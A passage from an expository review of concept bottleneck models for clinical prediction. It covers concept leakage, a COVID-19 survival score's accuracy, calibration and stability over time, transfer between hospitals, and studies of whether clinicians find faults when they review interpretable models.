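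The COVID-19 score is open to the same problem. Halpern and colleagues used a random draw to turn each concept probability into a yes or a no. Zhou and colleagues instead gave the Cox model the probability itself because it can provide more granular information. Two patients without diabetes might have estimated diabetes probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30 only because one has more hospital orders, and the Cox model can use that difference to predict severe disease.

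An auditor could use a concept that should be irrelevant to test for leakage, which occurs when a concept's estimates carry information about the outcome that its true labels don't. In the hospital data, for example, the auditor could train a classifier for a past ankle sprain. If the estimated probability of a sprain predicted severe COVID-19 much better than the recorded sprain did, the auditor would know that estimates built from these features carry general information about risk. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) ranks concepts by how weakly their true labels are related to the outcome, then checks whether estimates of the weakest ones predict the outcome better than the true labels do. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard bottleneck model trained on expert labels had leakage of 0.10 for bird photographs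 and 0.41 for celebrity faces, so good labels don't prevent leakage.

### Measured causes and design advice

Parisini and colleagues tested their scores on three artificial datasets, the bird photographs, and 6,498 images of skin lesions with 18 concepts. Independently trained models that pass only yes-or-no values to the second stage should have no leakage by the paper's definition. Both scores were close to zero for these models, but an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was well above zero.

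They then trained many models with different amounts of leakage and compared the scores with the damage done by interventions. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the interconcept score. The older measure's correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new scores are clearly better, but both had their lowest correlation on the skin lesions, the only medical data in the study, so it is too early to rely on them alone in a hospital.

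The experiments point to four causes of leakage:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage rose when training gave little weight to concept accuracy. Raising the weight helped only up to a point, after which leakage levelled off above zero. Very high weights sometimes hurt the predictions or increased leakage again.
- **A concept format with too much room.** Yes-or-no concepts leaked more as log-odds than as probabilities, because log-odds can take any value.
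- **A missing concept.** Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A second stage that is too simple.** When the outcome depended on combinations of concepts and the second stage could only add them up, leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons.

A Cox model adds up its inputs, so the last cause matters for survival scores. If diabetes and obesity together are much more dangerous than their separate effects suggest, joint training can change the diabetes estimate so that it represents the combination. This can't happen in the COVID-19 score, because the classifiers are fixed before the Cox model is fitted. The Cox model can still use any extra information the classifiers contain.

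Parisini and colleagues advise builders to first predict the outcome from the true concepts, using a simple model and then more flexible ones. If only the flexible models do well, the second stage needs more flexibility. If none does, the list of concepts is incomplete, and builders who can't get more labelled concepts should conclude that the data don't suit a concept-based model. If some model does well, they should choose a format no richer than the labels, give concept accuracy a fairly high weight, and use the two scores to tune it.

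Zhou and colleagues couldn't have followed the first step, because they had anchors instead of true concepts. The step might have shown that the 21 concepts leave out something that predicts severe disease, as their mixed model's use of blood urea nitrogen and three drug orders suggests.

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to block leakage by changing the model's structure. They tested this on pictures of clothing, using eight concepts, such as "tops", that don't fully determine the type of garment. The true concepts allow an accuracy of 60%, but a standard bottleneck model reached 91%, and its accuracy fell back to about 60% as the researchers corrected its concepts. When they let each concept affect only the garments it was relevant to, the excess disappeared and accuracy was 57%. This remedy doesn't transfer easily to survival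 scores, because they have a single outcome that every concept may affect, which may leave no irrelevant links to cut.

### The case for allowing some leakage

The clothing results also show that removing leakage can make a model much less accurate, and 57% accuracy is of little use when 91% is possible. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage usually sacrifices too much accuracy. It argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every important concept in advance. A model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate, according to the paper, and people won't use an inaccurate model.

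Espinosa Zarlenga proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it, and calls it benign if it meets two conditions. The model's internal values must hold all the information about the outcome that the listed concepts miss, and the information about each concept must stay in the part of those values that an intervention changes. A clinician can then correct "diabetes" without disturbing the other information.

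To encourage this, training adds a third term to the usual errors on the outcome and the concepts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\left[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\right]$$

This is the average error on the outcome when every estimated concept is replaced with its true value $c$. The term penalises a model that performs badly once someone corrects its concepts. The proof covers only the first condition and assumes the second. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that the second holds because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and keeping each concept in one place is simpler than copying it elsewhere.

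The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model was trained with the new term and had 500 unnamed values, which could carry any information, in addition to the 22 concepts. The other was an independently trained bottleneck model with little leakage. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independently trained one. Its concepts were about as accurate, with an average AUC of 93.7% compared with 93.9%, and its predictions improved when the researchers corrected its concepts.

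Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the models used the concepts by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, although the leaky model had 522 inputs. Two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the new term, the leaky model shared only 2.01, so the favourable result depends on training with this term, which requires true concept values for the training patients. Most hospitals lack these values.

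The evidence shows that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts account for the predictions. The top five weights don't measure how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together, since hundreds of small weights can outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed values contribute a lot. For at least 25.7% of the birds, the leaky model was right and the low-leakage model, with the same named concepts, was wrong.

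The intervention results also need care, because the new term trains the model to do well on the same test that is used to judge it. Parisini and colleagues found this problem in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers and are trained with corrected concepts. These models can respond well to interventions despite severe leakage. In two of five datasets, they had learned to store more information about the outcome in the numbers that a correct intervention would select. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) continues the debate.

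### What a partial explanation is worth

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that people can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. This reply confuses explaining a patient's outcome with explaining the model's score. If a low-leakage model has too few concepts, they can't explain why one patient became severely ill and another didn't, but they can fully account for the score because nothing else went into it. A leaky model predicts the outcome better, but its concepts leave part of its score unexplained.

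Whether accuracy or a full explanation matters more depends on the reader. For a doctor deciding whom to watch overnight, a more accurate score with a partial explanation may well be better, and the doctor can still correct a wrong concept. But suppose an auditor finds that the named concepts add 0.6 to a patient's log hazard and the unnamed values add 1.0. The auditor can explain why the hazard is 1.8 times higher, but not the further 2.7-fold increase. If the model relies on saline drips or the time of a blood test, it could do so entirely through the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks. An auditor still has to look for them, because finding them is much of the job.

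A partial explanation should come with a measure of how much it explains. Kalampalikis and colleagues propose one, Concept Channel Importance, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive power between the concepts and everything else. They aim for a concept share above one half. That may be enough to make corrections effective, but a model could meet that target with 49% of its predictive power unexplained by the concepts, which is far too much for an auditor who has to account for the whole score.

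A hospital score can use named raw features to capture what its concepts miss, as Zhou and colleagues' mixed model does with drug orders. Photographs don't allow this because pixels have no useful names, so whatever the bird concepts miss has to go into unnamed values. In a model with 500 unnamed values, the same drug orders could have raised the score just as much without appearing anywhere in the explanation.

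## Accuracy, calibration and stability compared with raw features

A bottleneck prevents drug orders from being direct inputs to the COVID-19 score, but it also loses some of the information they carry about the patient. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this loss using the C-index on their test patients. The ranges are 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples.

| Test patients | Raw positive anchors | Learned concepts | Learned concepts + numeric | Learned concepts + all features | All features |
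|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.844 (0.836–0.851) | 0.858 (0.851–0.865) | 0.858 (0.851–0.865) | 0.872 (0.865–0.877) | 0.872 (0.866–0.878) |
| Inpatients | 0.665 (0.650–0.680) | 0.699 (0.685–0.713) | 0.695 (0.681–0.710) | 0.715 (0.702–0.728) | 0.717 (0.703–0.730) |
| Outpatients | 0.756 (0.709–0.796) | 0.798 (0.757–0.834) | 0.814 (0.777–0.849) | 0.879 (0.858–0.901) | 0.880 (0.860–0.901) |

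Out of 1,000 comparable pairs of patients, a score using only the anchor codes orders 844 correctly, one using the learned concepts orders 858, and one using the raw features of the full record orders 872. The learned concepts therefore close half the gap between the anchor codes and the raw features. Adding the concepts to all the raw features does not improve the ordering.

The overall intervals for these three models barely overlap. A more sensitive test would calculate the difference between two models' C-indices on each bootstrap sample, because a sample with many hard cases lowers both. The paper reports only a separate interval for each model.

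The concept model does much worse among outpatients than it does overall. It scores 0.798 for outpatients, compared with 0.880 for the raw-feature model, so it puts 202 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order instead of 120. The intervals for the two scores don't overlap. Among inpatients, the concept model scores only 0.018 lower than the raw-feature model.

Laboratory values and other numerical features close little of the outpatient gap, so most of the raw-feature model's advantage must come from its other inputs, such as drug orders and diagnosis codes. Part of that advantage could reflect treatment that had already begun, such as intravenous saline ordered on the day of the test, and that part would not help warn clinicians. An auditor could check this by comparing the two models only on outpatients with no recent hospital drug orders.

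### How the two settings lift the overall figure

The concept model's overall C-index is higher than its C-index for inpatients or outpatients alone, because the overall figure also counts pairs of one inpatient and one outpatient, which are easy to order.

Take the hypothetical hospital in which 300 of 1,000 inpatients and 50 of 1,000 outpatients develop severe disease, and match everyone who becomes severely ill with everyone who doesn't:

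| Pair | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two inpatients | 210,000 | 36% |
| Two outpatients | 47,500 | 8% |
| One of each | 320,000 | 55% |

In 285,000 of the mixed pairs, the inpatient is the one who becomes severely ill. A score based only on the patient's location would order those pairs correctly and do no better than chance on pairs from the same setting, for a C-index of 0.72. It would be useless to a doctor on a ward, where every patient has the same location.

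By the same arithmetic, the loss among outpatients barely changes the overall C-index. In this example, pairs of outpatients make up 8% of all pairs, so a fall of 0.082 in their C-index lowers the overall figure by only 0.007. The real share is unknown, but the wide intervals for outpatients suggest that few of those in the test set became severely ill.

Location also complicates the comparison with earlier scores. Covichem had a C-index of 0.598 after refitting, while the Galloway score had 0.745 as published and 0.810 after refitting. The refitted Galloway model uses eleven variables, such as age, oxygen saturation and albumin, but not where the patient was tested. Among inpatients, its C-index was 0.699, the same as the concept model's. The concept model's higher overall C-index therefore comes entirely from comparisons among outpatients and between outpatients and inpatients.

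### Calibration

Zhou and colleagues plotted calibration for the concept-only model and for the mixed model, which combines concepts with all features. At 14 days, the mixed model slightly underestimated risk in its highest-risk groups, while the concept-only model's predictions looked closer to the observed rates. D-calibration, which covers the whole follow-up, also looked better for the concept-only model. They did not plot calibration for the All Features model, so we can't tell whether concepts give better-calibrated risks than raw features alone.

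The Lasso penalty may explain the difference better than the concepts do. It shrinks coefficients, which pulls predictions towards the middle. For example, suppose a typical patient has a 5% risk over 14 days and a high-risk patient's log hazard should be 2.0 higher. If the penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fifth, the model adds only 1.6 and predicts a 22% risk for the high-risk patient instead of 32%. Shrinking all coefficients equally keeps patients in the same order, so the C-index doesn't change. The mixed model, with half as many inputs as the concept-only model, may have had the stronger penalty.

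For both models, the calibration plots can't reveal errors caused by censoring patients at discharge. The usual method estimates observed risk from the same censored data, assuming that patients who leave are like those who stay. For example, if 60 of the 100 patients in a risk group recover and go home on day 5, and 10 of the remaining 40 enter intensive care on day 8, the true risk is 10%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. A Cox model fitted to such data would also tend towards 25%, so it would appear well calibrated.

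Calibration can fail over time even if the ranking holds. *Clinical Characterization and Prediction of Clinical Severity of SARS-CoV-2 Infection* used a US national database and found that mortality among hospitalized patients fell from 16.4% in March and April 2020 to 8.6% in September and October. A model that learned the spring rates would have predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred in the autumn, even if it still ranked patients perfectly. The COVID-19 study reports only the C-index for its tests over time, so those results can't reveal this kind of error.

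### Do concepts hold up better over time?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models with learned concepts may be more resilient over time than models on raw features. The table gives the concept-only model's C-index minus the All Features model's for each training date and test season, calculated from the published values. A positive difference means the concept-only model had the higher C-index.

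| Trained to the end of | Spring 2020 | Summer 2020 | Fall 2020 | Winter 2020 | Spring 2021 | Summer 2021 | Fall 2021 | Winter 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | −0.045 | −0.040 | +0.014 | +0.011 | −0.009 | −0.008 | +0.022 | +0.059 |
| Summer 2020 | – | +0.144 | +0.169 | +0.145 | +0.163 | +0.120 | +0.155 | +0.193 |
| Fall 2020 | – | – | −0.015 | −0.018 | −0.013 | −0.027 | −0.009 | +0.002 |
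| Winter 2020 | – | – | – | +0.105 | +0.155 | +0.108 | +0.116 | +0.176 |
| Spring 2021 | – | – | – | – | −0.015 | −0.028 | −0.010 | +0.003 |
| Summer 2021 | – | – | – | – | – | −0.030 | −0.014 | 0.000 |
| Fall 2021 | – | – | – | – | – | – | −0.013 | +0.003 |
| January 12, 2022 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | +0.001 |

The concept model is ahead in 20 of the 36 comparisons, and its average lead across all 36 is 0.044. Two training dates, the end of summer 2020 and the end of winter 2020, account for that lead. Without them, the raw-feature model is ahead in 15 of the remaining 24 comparisons, and its average lead across all 24 is 0.007.

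The raw-feature models from those two dates were poor from the start, rather than decaying over time. The one trained to the end of summer 2020 had a C-index of 0.713 on test patients from that summer, while the previous season's model scored 0.903 on the same patients. The winter 2020 model started at 0.749, while the models from the adjacent seasons started at 0.882 and 0.818.

The spring 2020 models are better evidence of ageing, and here the concept model aged better than the raw-feature model. Some seasons are easier to predict than others, so it is fairer to compare an old model with a freshly trained one on the same patients than to compare its scores across seasons. In fall 2021, the raw-feature model from spring 2020 scored 0.042 lower than a fresh one, and the concept model 0.007 lower. In winter 2021, the losses were 0.067 and 0.009. Zhou and colleagues point out that the raw-feature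 model fell from 0.842 in its first season to 0.808 in fall 2021, while the concept model rose from 0.797 to 0.830, but these changes may partly reflect how easy each season was to predict.

That advantage had disappeared by the next usable training date. Neither of the models trained on data through the end of fall 2020 performed more than 0.010 worse than a newly trained model in fall 2021 or winter 2021.

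The table has no intervals, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The interval for the whole test set is about 0.007 on either side. Each season has about an eighth of the patients, so its interval would be nearly three times as wide. Patients in the last column also had at most about three weeks of follow-up, because winter begins on December 21 and the data end on January 12.

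### Fading proxies or unstable selection

The concept model may perform better because proxies in the raw features can change in what they indicate about a patient, as dexamethasone orders probably did after the trial results of June 2020. A raw-feature model trained that spring couldn't have learned the later association, which is consistent with the decline in performance over time in the first row of the table.

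The two bad training dates probably reflect a problem in choosing the features. Fading proxies can't explain them, because the model from the end of summer 2020 did much worse than the one from spring on the same seasons, despite having seen more recent data. Zhou and colleagues aimed for about ten features each season, but that doesn't guarantee that those ten predict well. Many of the 139 raw features overlap, so a small change in the data can lead the Lasso to keep a different set. If it dropped the place of the test, the C-index could fall sharply. The concept model has only 21 candidates, chosen by clinicians, so there are fewer bad sets to pick.

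The number of candidates can't fully explain the collapse, because the mixed model had even more candidates and didn't collapse, beginning at 0.847 and 0.846 on the two bad dates. Perhaps the Lasso was unlikely to drop strong concepts such as "inpatient". The mixed model still scored below the concept-only model in 35 of the 36 comparisons, but it scored 0.014 higher when trained on the whole period. This reversal also suggests that the selection procedure affected the seasonal results.

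Later work on the same health system, Zhou, Chen and Lipton's *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), helps to separate the explanations. They used records of 35,293 of the system's COVID-19 patients, 1,516 of whom died within 90 days. They trained ordinary models on raw features every month and tested each on all later months. Performance varied most early in the pandemic, when there were few patients, and became steadier from December 2020. Training on the full history beat training on the latest four months, but the advantage disappeared when they cut the full history to the same number of patients. Sample size therefore mattered more than how recent the data were.

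Small samples could explain the bad model from summer 2020, but they explain the one from winter 2020 less well, because its training data ran to March 2021 and included the large winter surge. Raw-feature models in the later study were fairly steady by then, so the limit of about ten features is the more likely cause. The outcomes differ, so this isn't a direct replication. The 2023 paper repeats the claim that concepts are more robust, but it cites the earlier study instead of testing concepts again.

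An auditor with the original data could settle much of this. They could list the features chosen at each date, since the paper gives them only for the models trained on the whole period. They could also choose the penalty by cross-validation and repeat the comparison. Finally, they could add the model on raw anchors to the seasonal tests, which leave it out. If that model held up as well as the learned concepts, the benefit would come from a short list of inputs that clinicians chose, and a hospital could get that benefit without any concept classifiers.

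Zhou, Chen and Lipton also give a reason to discount the headline C-indices, which come from models trained on patients from the whole study period. No hospital could have had such a model before the period ended. Across their datasets, models trained this way mostly had higher C-indices than any model a hospital could have deployed at the time.

### When the record system changes

The strongest evidence that grouping features helps over time comes from another hospital. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied 21,877 intensive-care stays in Boston between 2001 and 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. The study compared models that used 181 raw laboratory tests and vital signs with models that used 68 groups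 defined by hand by experts, such as one for every way of measuring glucose.

They retrained the models each year on all earlier data and tested them on the next year. For predicting death with logistic regression, the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year was 0.13 with raw features and 0.01 with grouped features. With a random forest, the falls were 0.29 and 0.06. Average performance was also better with grouped features. For logistic regression, it was 0.81, compared with 0.64 with raw features. Grouping features automatically by the medical terms in their descriptions helped some models but not the random forest.

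These groups differ from learned concepts. "Glucose" is a measurement that experts had matched across both systems, whereas "diabetes" in the COVID-19 score is a classifier's estimate from the raw codes. If the codes change, the classifier loses its inputs just as a raw-feature model does. The protection in Boston came from people who knew that items 211 and 220045 recorded the same thing.

Learned concepts could still make a risk score easier to repair after a hospital changes its software. The hospital could redefine the anchors, retrain the classifiers on the new records and keep the old survival coefficients, rather than wait until enough patients had become severely ill to estimate new ones. But this works only if the new "diabetes" estimates have the same scale and meaning as the old ones, and an error in $\delta$, the share of patients with the concept who have its anchor, could easily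 change the scale.

### Other hospitals

Zhou and colleagues used data from one health system and left transfer between hospitals to future work. A model can perform worse outside the setting where it was developed. Yang and colleagues cite the early Epic sepsis model, whose developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while an external evaluation on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63.

Some evidence suggests that local practice causes part of such losses. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift (2026)* trained a model to ignore signals that vary with hospitals' working practices. At a hospital left out of training, its AUROC was 2.3 points higher than a standard model's and its calibration error was 29% lower, with no loss at the training hospitals. This supports the worry about drug orders as proxies, but the method used no named concepts.

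A concept layer doesn't automatically remove the effects of local practice. The COVID-19 score's largest hazard ratio, 7.23, is for "inpatient", and how much risk that concept indicates depends on whom the hospital admits. If another hospital also admits many mild cases, its inpatients are at lower risk on average, so the coefficient is too large for them even though the concept has the same name.

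*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of learned concepts at other hospitals. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract concepts from the abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results of 14,652 patients. They looked for links between each concept and 141 diseases that began one to four years after the scan, and found 4,463 strong associations involving 397 concepts. They then applied the same extractors to other patients without retraining or recalibration.

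| Test group | Associations that reproduced |
|---|---|
| Other patients at the original site (3,667) | 69.3% |
| First external site (17,224 patients) | 74.3% |
| Second external site, in another state | 54.7%, without laboratory concepts |

Associations based on ordinary diagnosis codes reproduced less often, in 49.1% of cases at the original site and 63.9% at the first external one. So learned concepts can keep much of their meaning when used at another site. The percentages also depend on sample size, because an association counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant, which is easier to reach in a larger group. This is why the first external site could have a higher percentage than the original one.

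The coefficients in a risk score must be about the right size, not just statistically significant. One of the concepts, cirrhosis with swollen veins, predicted later liver cancer at every site. The odds ratio per standard deviation was 2.45 in the original data and 2.55 in other patients from that site, but 1.73 and 1.64 at the two external sites. On the log scale, the effect at 1.64 is little more than half the effect at 2.45. A score that kept the original coefficient would still have ranked patients in the right direction at the external sites, but it would have exaggerated the differences between them. Holland and colleagues tested associations and yes-or-no predictions, and did not build a survival score.

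Few studies have tested concept-based survival scores outside their original data. Kirpichenko and colleagues simulated their event times, and Gao and colleagues drew training and test patients from the same public collection. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts (2024)* proposes concept bottlenecks built from medical texts to help image classifiers generalize to new hospitals, but these classifiers predict labels rather than the time until an event. Such tests are also rare for survival models in general. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift (2025)* found only one earlier study of how well they transfer, in which methods meant to improve transfer gained little.

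A proper test over time would follow a design like that of *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model (2026)*. That study trained and tuned a model of deaths in intensive care on patients from 2008 to 2016, then froze it and tested it on 6,142 stays from 2017 to 2019 and 4,753 from 2020 to 2022. The recalibration also used only the earlier data. A similar test of the COVID-19 score would have to freeze the concept classifiers and every $\delta$ too, or it would measure a different model.

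A concept-based score that passes at a hospital similar to the one where it was developed could still give the wrong risks at a hospital with sicker patients or different admission rules, so its developers should test it at one or more hospitals that differ in these ways. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts (2026)* recommends choosing a prognostic model partly by how closely the survival curve of its original patients matches that of the new ones, instead of relying on its reputation or past validations.

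## Whether people find more faults when they review concepts

Testing a risk score at another hospital can show that it fails, but a person still has to find out why. Named concepts are supposed to make the reason easier to find. The most direct evidence that they do comes from two clinical teams at the University of California, San Francisco, who reviewed concept-based models in rounds and published the faults they found.

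### Two models reviewed in rounds

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, describe HACHI, a procedure in which an AI agent builds a small risk model from clinical notes and a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews it. Each concept is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the note mentions the patient having a headache. In each round the agent works as follows:

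1. A language model lists the keyphrases in every patient's notes.
2. A regression finds the keyphrases most strongly associated with the outcome, after adjusting for the concepts already in the model.
3. The language model turns these keyphrases into candidate questions and answers each question for every patient.
4. A logistic regression with a Lasso penalty weights the answers. A candidate replaces an existing concept if it raises the AUC on validation patients.

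The team then meets to review a web page that shows the concepts and their weights, the language model's answers for each note, the patients the model got wrong, and its performance on held-out patients. Team members can change the agent's instructions, the data or the fitting procedure before the next round. Each review took one to two hours.

The first model predicts which children will be diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury after they come to an emergency department with a head injury. Doctors need such predictions because a CT scan can find the injury but exposes the child to radiation. The team used records of 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without it, and limited the model to five concepts.

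| Round | Concepts and weights | AUC | Fault the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness 2.70, brain bleed 1.74, neurological event 1.58, note mentions coma score 1.23, no seizures 1.10 | 0.92 | Data leakage; a concept that reflects how staff write notes |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness 3.46, normal coma score at age 2 or over 1.50, convulsions 1.04, altered mental state 0.82, intact cranial nerves −0.65 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raises the risk |
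| 3 | Loss of consciousness 4.34, history of mild brain injury 1.41, swelling at the back of the head 1.21, vision changes 1.07, intact memory −0.53 | 0.90 | AUC of 0.93 at one site and 0.71 at the other |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness 1.58, altered mental state 0.73, headache 0.25, head trauma 0.08, normal gait −0.22 | 0.91 | The team stopped here, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.80 |

The concept "brain bleed" made the team suspicious because doctors usually learn about a bleed from a CT scan, and the model is supposed to help them decide whether to order one. The researchers had tried to keep scan results out, mainly by using only notes written before the scan. But many children had come from another hospital, which had already scanned and diagnosed them. Removing everyone with earlier scan results cut the number of cases from 400 to 304. A timestamp check would have found nothing wrong, so this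 is good evidence that a readable concept name can expose data leakage.

The coma score is a standard measure of how conscious a patient is. The concept in round 1 recorded only whether the note mentioned the score, so it partly measured how staff document patients who worry them. The team told the agent to ask about the patient instead of the note. In round 2, the model gave a normal coma score a weight that raised the patient's risk, which contradicts clinical intuition. The data scientists then changed the procedure to accept a concept only if the sign of its weight matched the sign the language model predicted.

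The team found the gap between sites by calculating the AUC separately for each campus, which is possible with any model, but the concepts helped to explain it. Three quarters of the patients came from the Oakland campus, a referral centre for serious injuries. Loss of consciousness separated the two groups of children well there, but not at the Mission Bay campus. Giving the campuses equal weight in training raised the AUC at Mission Bay from 0.71 to 0.80 and left Oakland's unchanged.

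The second model uses anaesthetists' preoperative notes to predict kidney injury in the seven days after general surgery. It uses ten concepts and records of 800 patients with the injury and 800 without it. In round 1 its AUC was only 0.60. The reviewers noticed that every concept described the patient and none described the operation, which often matters more. The default instructions had asked only about patients. After the team added surgical factors, asked for more specific concepts and supplied examples, the AUC rose to 0.70.

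The reviewers then objected that two clinicians could give different answers to a concept as vague as "high-risk surgery". The agent added examples, such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss above 500 ml, and made the other concepts similarly precise. The AUC rose to 0.73. Among later patients, from April to December 2024, the AUCs for the three rounds were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the gain from round 2 persisted but the small gain from clearer definitions did not. Clear definitions are still useful if clinicians will be answering the questions themselves.

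Reviewers can overlook faults even in a list this short. In round 1 of the brain injury model, having no seizures raised the predicted risk, which is as odd as the finding about the coma score. In round 1 of the kidney model, a low red-cell count lowered the predicted risk, although doctors usually consider anaemia a danger in surgery. Neither fault appears in the published feedback for those rounds.

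Both final models had higher AUCs than older scores and long, unrefined lists of factors. For brain injury, the final model had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a one-off list and 0.75 for the standard American decision rule. For kidney injury, the final model had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a list of 30 concepts and 0.64 to 0.66 for an established score. These comparisons test the agent's search and the human review together, so they don't show how much the review contributed.

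They also don't show that reviewing concepts works better than reviewing raw features, because no team reviewed raw features. That comparison would have been easy to arrange, since the agent fits a regression on keyphrases in every round. A phrase such as "subdural hematoma" (a kind of brain bleed) with a large weight might have exposed the leakage just as quickly. The reviewers had also co-written the paper. Nobody planted faults, so there is no way to know what share of the existing faults the teams found.

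The outcomes were yes-or-no diagnoses, so neither study involved censoring or hazard ratios. Their concepts were also easier to check than those in the COVID-19 score. A reviewer who doubts an answer about headaches can read the note, whereas the "diabetes" estimate in the COVID-19 score depends on up to 138 coefficients.

### Transparent models can make errors harder to notice

Controlled experiments are less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its coefficients.

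People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

To test whether people notice a serious mistake, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see that coefficient corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

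This is probably because the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual.

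These participants priced apartments and, in the first two experiments, rated how confident they were that each prediction was right. Their task was not to look for faults in the coefficients. If asked directly whether a third bathroom adds $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment, they might well say no. The experiments do suggest that reviewers should look at some patients and write down what they expect before they see any coefficients.

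A shorter list of concepts might also help. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online. Some marked which concepts were present in a photograph and then chose which of four labels the model had given it. Others saw only example photographs for each label.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts recognised | Correct guesses of the model's label |
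|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept when there were 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were 8, and they missed more concepts. Concepts gave little advantage over example photographs, which took less time. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

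The 14 concepts in the COVID-19 model fall within the range that people accept, but the full route, with up to 1,946 coefficients, exceeds it. Clinicians who know the field could probably cope with more than 32 items, though there is no reason to think they could check hundreds as carefully.

### Clinicians and biased models

Medical training does not solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. For some patients they also saw a model's prediction, and half the clinicians saw an explanation with it. Three predictions came from an ordinary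 model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model caused a loss of 11.3 points, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of them (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but the biased model still did clear harm when clinicians saw an explanation.

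According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray that highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

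A named concept might have worked better. A clinician has to infer from a bright patch on the bones that the model is using age, but a list of concepts could show "aged 80 or over" with its weight. However, old people do get pneumonia more often, so the item could look reasonable. The clinician would need to notice that its weight was far too large, and the name would not help with that.

Explanations based on raw features have had mixed results too. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. The tool charts a patient's predicted risk over time, ranks the features behind it and adds a summary by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, including some nurses and students, each judged five patients with the tool and five without it. The researchers made sure the model was wrong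 about some patients.

Eight clinicians in one kidney department got 72.5% of their cases right with AICare (29 of 40) and 62.5% without it (25 of 40). The difference could easily be chance. Senior clinicians went from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, and junior ones from 11 to 9 out of 15. The model alone was correct for eight of the ten patients, so clinicians using it would have done slightly better by always following it.

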